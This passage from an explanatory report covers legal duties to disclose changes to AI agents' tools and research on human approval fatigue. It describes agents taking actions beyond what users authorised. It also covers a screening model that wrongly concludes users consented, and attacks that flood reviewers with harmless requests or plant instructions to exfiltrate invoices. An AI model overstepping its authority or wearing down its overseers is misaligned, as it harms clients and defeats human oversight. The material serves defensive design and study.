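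The firm can't make the connector's maker adopt this design, but it can put the check in its own gateway, the last point where it can stop an email. The refusal message should list what the agent may still do. When the protected service blocked publishing to the live version, the agents published to a separately approved test version in 11 of the 12 runs, as instructed. Similarly, the bookkeeping agent could save the email as a draft and ask a staff member to handle it.

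## What does the law require to be disclosed, and to whom?

No general law in the EU or the United States requires the maker of the bookkeeping firm's connector to announce the update beforehand. If one did, the firm would have less to enforce at its own gateway. Several laws do require one party to tell another about a change, but mostly for high-risk systems, personal data or security flaws.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which regulate AI systems by risk. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that enters invoices and emails staff is in neither group. The European Commission says in its FAQ that changes to an AI system over time have no legal implications in principle, although a substantial modification of a high-risk system may require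 a new assessment. When it prepared the act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall outside the regulated categories.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet either. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) moves the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Standards bodies had published only one of them by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

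### From model developers to businesses and the public

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended act, already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and make it available to businesses that build AI systems on those models. The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, release date, maximum input size and how it can interact with outside software.

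"Make available" is a weak duty, because a developer could meet it by replacing a file on its website without telling anyone. The duty is owed to the business that builds the system. The accounting platform would therefore be entitled to the documentation for a new model, and the bookkeeping firm would depend on the platform to pass anything on. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk.

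A business that retrains a model can become a model provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the retraining uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The law firm Slaughter and May considers this threshold quite high. Connecting a tool involves no training, so it can't make a business a model provider.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a developer to post a public report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

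SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to disclose. Outsiders can therefore check whether a developer follows its own standard. Because each developer sets that standard itself, one might publish a new report when it gives an existing model control of a computer, and another might not.

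New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. Under both laws, a business whose agent runs on a developer's model has to find the published report for itself.

### From the provider of a high-risk system to its operator

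Under the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must give the operator instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and the maintenance it needs, including software updates. They must also list any changes the provider planned when it first assessed the system.

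A retailer might buy an agent to rank job applicants, which is an Annex III use. The provider might explain in the instructions that it will retrain the ranking model every year on recent applications, so the retailer would know what to expect, possibly long in advance. But Article 13 doesn't expressly require the provider to notify the retailer on the day of the change, and it gives the retailer no right to keep the old version. Since the instructions have to be correct, the provider would presumably need to revise them after any change that made them wrong.

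The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools for it to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. If the recruitment agent used the same email connector as the bookkeeping firm, the agent's provider and the connector's maker would need such an agreement. The agreement could oblige the maker to announce any widening of the connector's inputs in advance, though the article doesn't specifically require this.

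The duty doesn't apply to tools that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, so many MCP servers may be exempt. For other tools, the article allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms, and a standard clause on tool changes would be useful.

### What is a substantial modification?

The act's main rule on later changes concerns substantial modifications of high-risk systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report for the think tank CERRE, breaks the definition into parts. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the act's requirements), and if it has one of two effects:

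- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.
- It alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Whoever made the change becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. A business also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

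In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, so the HR department would have made the retailer the provider of a high-risk AI system, perhaps without realising it.

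The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Schnurr finds no direct duty on a business that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The business, as the new provider, has to register the system in an EU database, but the original provider may not look there. The original provider can therefore be required to help a business it doesn't know about, and it may be unable to warn that business of a problem.

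A high-risk system on the market before the new start date can stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as its design remains unchanged. According to the Council of the EU's text, any "significant change" to the design after that date requires the provider to comply in full. A provider that connects a major new tool to an older recruitment agent in 2028 could therefore bring the whole agent under the rules.

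The Commission plans separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June 2026, Schnurr described both as still in development. In July, the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) expected the value-chain guidelines by the end of September. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft at that point. The closest official substitute is the EU's guide to its product rules. In Schnurr's summary, a change to a product already on sale is substantial if the first risk assessment did not cover it, it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, and it requires extra safeguards.

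### Does adding a tool to an agent count?

Adding external tools to an AI agent may affect its compliance if the agent is high-risk. Schnurr lists this change alongside new data sources and revised instructions to the model, but the list is a proposal for the Commission's guidelines and has no legal force.

The answer for the recruitment agent would depend on the tool. A tool that books interview rooms probably changes nothing the provider assessed. A tool that reads applicants' social media posts gives the agent new data about them and could affect its accuracy and bias, so it probably counts unless the provider planned for it. An update that lets the email tool write to applicants is harder to judge, because it changes little if the agent only confirms appointments but weakens human oversight if the agent starts sending rejections that no recruiter has read.

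The legal test therefore differs from the technical tests for widening. The connector's update at the bookkeeping firm widens the grant but doesn't modify a high-risk system. Schnurr describes an HR department that lowers its shortlist cut-off through the supplier's own settings page. This may change the system's risks even though no tool or permission changes. Replacing the underlying model may also count as a modification, depending on its effects and on whether the provider planned for it.

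Whether a later tool counts as unforeseen depends largely on how broadly the provider writes the first assessment. A declaration that the agent "may connect to any tool", written so that no later addition is unforeseen, should carry little weight, because nobody can assess the risks of a tool that doesn't exist yet. Schnurr similarly argues that when a system continues to learn, its planned changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

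Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to catch minor updates that together amount to a substantial one. He otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. That concern is reasonable, but the exemption would also suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series. The report's conclusions are Schnurr's own.

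General-purpose agents fit these rules worst. They usually have no initial conformity assessment against which to compare a change. If a company gives its staff an office assistant, and the assistant's developer later adds planning and outside tools, the assistant might begin screening CVs as part of a larger task. The act makes a business the provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but here nobody decided to change the purpose. Paul Weiss reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat an agentic system as a whole when deciding whether it can escape high-risk status, and the law firm Arthur Cox reports that they cover linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. The guidelines may settle whether the assistant is high-risk, but the company and the developer could still disagree about which of them is responsible.

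It is also unclear who is responsible when a tool supplier makes the change. Article 25 applies to any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Read literally, it could make the connector's supplier the provider of a recruitment agent that the supplier doesn't know about. The more natural reading is that the supplier has changed only its own product and the agent's provider remains responsible for the whole system.

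### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

US medical-device law has a more developed way to handle planned changes. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still requires one.

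For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans could plan to retrain it for new scanners and commit to releasing each version only if it misses no more tumours than the last. The FDA can refuse the plan. The procedure doesn't give hospitals that use the software a right to refuse individual updates, but the FDA can require labelling that keeps users informed as the device changes.

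An agent's operator could use the idea for changes it can describe precisely, such as letting the email tool send messages to a client's own employees, but not for tools nobody has specified yet.

A change approved in advance for one system can also have unreviewed effects on another. Schnurr describes a hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of A recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. C now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The maker of A should therefore notify the businesses whose systems depend on A's output, even when the regulator requires no new application.

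### From data processors to their customers

The nearest legal model for announcing a new tool supplier is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor may bring in another company (a sub-processor) only with the controller's written authorisation. If the controller has given a general authorisation, Article 28 requires the processor to tell the controller about every intended addition or replacement so that the controller can object.

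At the bookkeeping firm, each client might be the controller of its invoices and the firm might be the client's processor, with the accounting platform and the connector's maker as sub-processors. (A bookkeeper with more discretion can be a controller too.) If the platform wants to replace the connector's maker with another company, it has to tell the firm, and the firm has to tell its clients.

Unlike MCP's notice, this one goes to a particular customer, names the new company, arrives before any data moves, and calls for a decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has advised that the processor must actively point out each change. Giving customers access to a list that it updates from time to time, which is roughly what a tool server does, is not enough. The first processor also remains liable to the controller if the new company mishandles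 the data, so it has a reason to choose carefully.

The GDPR leaves the notice period to the contract, so a firm needs at least as much notice from its platform as it promises its clients. If the platform gives 14 days' notice and the firm has promised 30, the firm can't keep its promise. According to the Board, a controller that has given a general authorisation can be taken to have agreed if it doesn't object in time. Under the stricter option, the controller authorises each company by name and silence means refusal, which is safer for data such as bank details.

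The main limitation of Article 28 is that it covers who handles the data, not what their software can do. The update that allows outside addresses adds no sub-processor, because the connector still comes from the same company. If the maker started storing copies of messages with a new cloud company, the clients should hear about that company, but the GDPR requires no equivalent notice of the new copying feature. The copying might still be unlawful, because the maker must follow the controller's documented instructions. A supplier isn't a processor, and owes no such notice, if its tool runs entirely on the firm's computers and never sends the supplier any data.

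### To workers, consumers and people the agent contacts

From December 2027, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Operators of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must also inform those people. The law firm Steptoe advises telling them about the system's purpose, the type of decisions and the right to an explanation.

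Neither rule expressly requires another notice when the system changes. If the retailer has told applicants that it uses AI to rank them, it has met this duty even if the agent later starts reading their social media posts. The GDPR would partly fill this gap, because it generally requires an organisation to tell people when it collects data about them from other sources.

National law can give workers more rights than the AI Act does, and the Act leaves existing rules on consulting workers in place, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* shows. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce and use technology that can monitor employees. The council could therefore refuse a new tool that let an agent track how fast staff answered emails. This is one of the few cases in which people affected by a system have a legal say over a change to it.

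The European Commission explains that since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems, including agents, so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) adds that, under the Commission's guidelines, an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. These duties hardly mattered when the bookkeeping agent could write only to staff who knew about it. Once it can email strangers, such as the landlord, its messages probably need a disclosure. The landlord would then learn that an agent wrote the email, but not that the agent's permissions had recently been expanded.

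The EU's 2019 directive on digital content also requires a business to tell consumers clearly when it changes their digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the business must give notice in advance, and the consumer can usually end the contract within 30 days unless the business lets them keep the old version. These rules don't protect the bookkeeping firm, because it isn't a consumer. Even for consumers, it is debatable whether a new power makes a service worse.

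### Breaches and flaws have deadlines

The law sets exact deadlines mainly for reporting things that have already gone wrong. If the agent emails the electrician's bank details to a stranger, the GDPR treats this as a personal data breach. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the electrician is high, the controller must tell the electrician too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches. Paul Weiss notes that changes to the GDPR are going through a separate legislative process from the amendments to the AI Act.

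The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as software that a business installs. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

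These deadlines could apply if attackers exploited the flaw in the connector's PDF library, although the act may not cover a connector that is purely an online service. The update that allows outside addresses would not trigger the deadlines in either law. The update is not a flaw, because the software works as its maker intended, and there is no breach unless someone's data reaches the wrong person.

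From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act may also cover such updates. It has its own concept of substantial modification, and Schnurr reports that one question in draft guidance is whether an update enables new attack scenarios. An update that lets an installed email tool write to anyone arguably does, because an attacker could then plant an instruction that makes the agent send them invoices. The maker might then have to reassess its product, but the Act still wouldn't give customers a right to approve the update.

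### Who must tell whom

The table summarises the main duties. "Refuse" means a right under the rule to stop the change, not a customer's freedom to end the contract.

| Sender | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Can the recipient refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (AI Act) | Businesses that build on the model | Offering the model for integration | Documentation always up to date | No |
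| Frontier developer (SB 53) | Public | New or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | No |
| Provider of a high-risk system (AI Act) | Operator | Supplying the system | With the system, from December 2027 for Annex III | No |
| Tool supplier (AI Act) | Provider of a high-risk system | Supplying a tool for it | Set by their agreement | Only if the agreement allows it |
| Original provider (AI Act) | New provider | Substantial modification or new high-risk purpose | None fixed | Not applicable |
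| Device manufacturer (US law) | FDA | Seeking approval for planned changes | Before making them | Yes |
| Processor (GDPR) | Controller | New or replaced sub-processor | Before the change; contract sets the period | It can object |
| Employer (AI Act) | Workers and their representatives | High-risk system at work | Before first use, from December 2027 | Only under national law |
| Operator (AI Act) | People subject to Annex III decisions | Using the system for those decisions | None fixed; from December 2027 | No |
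| Controller (GDPR) | Regulator; people at high risk | Personal data breach | 72 hours; without undue delay | Not applicable |
| Manufacturer (Cyber Resilience Act) | National response team and ENISA | Exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Not applicable |

These laws don't generally require several notices that matter for agents. A tool supplier has no general duty to tell an operator that a tool can now do more, and a platform has no general duty to tell the bookkeeping firm that it has switched the agent to a newer model. The firm doesn't have to tell the electrician that its agent can now write to strangers, although the GDPR may require it to update its privacy information if it starts sharing data with new kinds of recipient.

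The firm can fill the first two gaps by contract. Its agreement with the platform could extend the sub-processor rule to cover new capabilities as well as new companies, requiring 30 days' notice of any change that lets a tool accept more, reach more data or run on a different model. The firm should also ask for its silence to count as refusal, and for the old version to remain available until it decides. A small firm may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, so standard clauses from the AI Office could help even businesses whose agents aren't high-risk.

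## Can approvers cope with the number of notices?

If the partner at the bookkeeping firm approves every notice without thinking about it, the safeguards described so far (detecting changes, finding the right person and holding the tool) achieve little except delay. They could even do harm, because the firm would have a record of a responsible person accepting a change that nobody had considered.

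Evidence from a related kind of request, the prompt to approve a single action, supports this worry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. High approval rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe and a careful reader would approve them too.

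A better test is to show people something they should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been more careless than they would be at work, because they used a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't easily explain the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces most prompts with review by a model.

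### Why people stop reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide on permission requests. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people who use coding agents. They then turned the recurring answers into a survey. Of the 115 practitioners who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Most practitioners judge a request by quick signs, such as whether it is read-only, whether it fits the task and how far the access extends, rather than working out everything it could do. About three-quarters of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully. Just under half believe they read requests carefully, a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third admit they have become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests,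 and another described giving up on review with three hours left to deliver some work.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of preference. This matters for products that use past approvals to predict what someone will accept. If the partner has approved twelve routine updates on busy afternoons, the host shouldn't treat the thirteenth as approved. The study relies on self-reports, so it can't show how many approvals fatigue caused.

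Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check every action closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because the heaviest users hear more about incidents and also face more prompts.

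Earlier software had the same problem. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. Research on browser warnings has also found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it (habituation). But people don't ignore every warning. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of security certificate warnings, but only about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings.

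### Are change notices different?

Approvers decide on changes much less often than on single actions, but each decision about a change matters more because it applies from then on.

Anthropic estimates that a developer must answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. By comparison, under the widening rule, the 15 popular third-party servers that Ameur and colleagues examined would each have produced about 40 questions on average over 21 months. An approver responsible for ten such servers would get roughly one question per working day. Newly added tools would increase that number, and grouping similar changes would reduce it.

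A prompt also interrupts a task, and clicking "Approve" is usually the quickest way back to work. The partner can decide on an update to the email tool without that pressure if the host keeps the old version running, but not if the host switches the tool off, because staff then can't send their queries until the partner accepts the update.

Studies of prompts show that people stop reading when they get many similar requests that are nearly always safe. These studies can't show what share of harmful changes a partner would miss when notices arrive once a day or once a week, and nobody has measured this.

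The nearest evidence is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which studied 400 people reviewing code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The share they approved rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

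Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the agents' code directly, so it may have improved. Most reviews without an approval also contained only comments, rather than rejections. Even so, the results suggest that making decisions larger and less frequent doesn't fully protect against fatigue. The median wait for a review was also 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to longer queues. An update at the firm could similarly spend longer on hold and still get less attention.

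### The cost of asking more often

If applications prompted for every tool not labelled safe, the share of destructive pairings that go unapproved would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% among those Yao and colleagues examined. But users would also see many more prompts for harmless tools. For tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairings with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

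Yao and colleagues counted prompts but did not measure whether anyone reads them. If users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, even this near-universal prompting would stop only about one dangerous call in eight. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every pairing is equally common.

Asking for approval more often could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then gets steadily worse. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. The result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so operators can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

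An attacker could exploit this fatigue. In one of Turan's simulations, where the software sent most routine actions for review, sending 50 harmless requests first got a malicious one approved 40% of the time. A malicious tool supplier could similarly release many trivial updates before a harmful one.

### Fewer and clearer questions

Of the remedies, asking approvers only about widenings has the best evidence for reducing the number of questions. It produces about a third as many questions about existing tools as full pinning does. But no study has tested whether approvers read the remaining questions more carefully.

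An operator can also make some questions unnecessary by limiting what the agent can affect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut permission prompts by 84%. At the bookkeeping firm, an email gateway that delivers only to staff would serve the same purpose.

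For the questions that remain, a host could show what has changed instead of the whole definition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These cases suggest that uninformative requests contribute to harm, but they don't show that better requests would have prevented it. A comparison of two schemas could be just as obscure to the partner as a command. A sentence such as "This tool can now email people outside the firm" would be more useful, and the host could show the maintainer the exact difference.

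Only indirect evidence supports batching notices. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may think harder about a whole plan, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach. Batching works best for changes with the same effect, like the two inputs that one supplier added to 37 tools. A monthly list of unrelated updates would interrupt approvers less often, but they could miss the outside addresses among the spelling corrections.

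### Deciding in advance

The partner could also set rules for whole classes of change. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar idea on single actions. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

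One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to participants. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How the group decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time per person, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
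| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Decided on actions a model referred | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan couldn't determine why these participants approved more than the others. The group had only 35 members, nothing real was at stake, and the difference between it and the group with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

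Participants who decided on every action still approved 40% of the unrequested ones, even though every prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

A rule made in advance protects the firm only if it decides the matter without asking anyone, as a ban on sending bank details to strangers does. "Ask" rules should be kept for changes that depend on the circumstances. "Allow" rules, on the other hand, can be too broad. Anthropic found that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost anything in practice.

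Narrower options can help approvers cope. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that replaces "Always allow" with several limited choices. For example, if an agent asks to search for prices, the user can allow searches in one file or in the whole sales folder. ConLeash then allows later calls within that choice and prompts the user again if the agent tries to search elsewhere.

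Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The increase is less of a concern than it would normally be, because each lasting permission covered less with ConLeash. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls needed no new prompt because an earlier choice covered them. Fifteen of the sixteen people preferred ConLeash. The study did not test whether participants chose sensible limits or became better at refusing dangerous requests.

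For the email connector, the partner's options might be "staff only", "staff and the client who submitted the invoice" or "anyone". The wording of such limits matters. ConLeash could not enforce a rule against adding "external attendees" to calendar events, because its rule language couldn't distinguish internal from external addresses, but it could handle a rule that named a company's email domain.

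### Letting a model screen the notices

A model doesn't get tired, so it could read every notice and pass only the important ones to the partner. Developers already use models this way for single actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI in which 720 actions would have interrupted a user. A separate model approved 713 and refused seven, and only three of those refusals led to a question for the user. In Anthropic's experiment, its screening model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers themselves blocked.

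These screens mainly check for actions that are dangerous in themselves, whereas emailing an invoice to a landlord is a problem only because nobody at the firm has agreed to it. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real agent sessions containing 291 calls that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic's screen stopped 2.1% of those calls, and ConLeash flagged 95.5%. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a limit.

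Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested an earlier version of its screen on 52 real actions that went beyond what its employees wanted. The screen missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

Yan's study includes the test that most resembles screening change notices. A model read the definitions of 120 tools and labelled what each could do. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. When the model reread ten difficult tools, it gave five of them different action labels. None of the definitions was deliberately misleading, as a malicious supplier's might be.

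Suppose the firm gets 100 notices a year and the partner ought to refuse or limit five of the changes. With such error rates, the screen would send the partner about eight notices, including four of the five serious ones. It would wrongly accept about two serious changes every three years. If the partner would catch 60% of the serious changes when reading all 100 notices, they would need to catch at least 70% of those among the eight for the screen to be worthwhile. That seems achievable, but nobody has tested it.

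A false alarm takes the partner a few minutes to check. A miss does more harm when the screen is checking a change notice than when it is checking a single action. Wrongly allowing one action sends one invoice to a stranger, but wrongly accepting the connector's update lets the agent keep emailing strangers until somebody notices. In the earlier example, that meant about 240 emails by the next quarterly review.

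The firm would be responsible for those emails. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes model screening as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and replacing the reviewer doesn't remove the firm's duties to its clients. The firm chose the screen and its settings. It may be able to recover some of its losses from the screen's developer if their contract allows, but developers don't promise perfect screening. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their screening doesn't guarantee security, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

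It is therefore safer to use a fixed comparison of the definitions to decide which updates to hold. A model can explain those updates, sort them by urgency or recommend refusal, but it shouldn't approve new authority over other people's data or money. The partner should also require approval for replacing the screening model.

The firm can test whether the partner still reads the notices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it notices. The maintainer could send the partner a mock notice every quarter, for example of a change that would make the connector forward all messages to its maker, and make sure that approving it has no effect. If the partner approves it, the firm knows it has a problem. Four refusals in a year are only weak evidence that the partner is reading carefully, because a partner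 who misses 30% of harmful changes would still pass all four tests about a quarter of the time.
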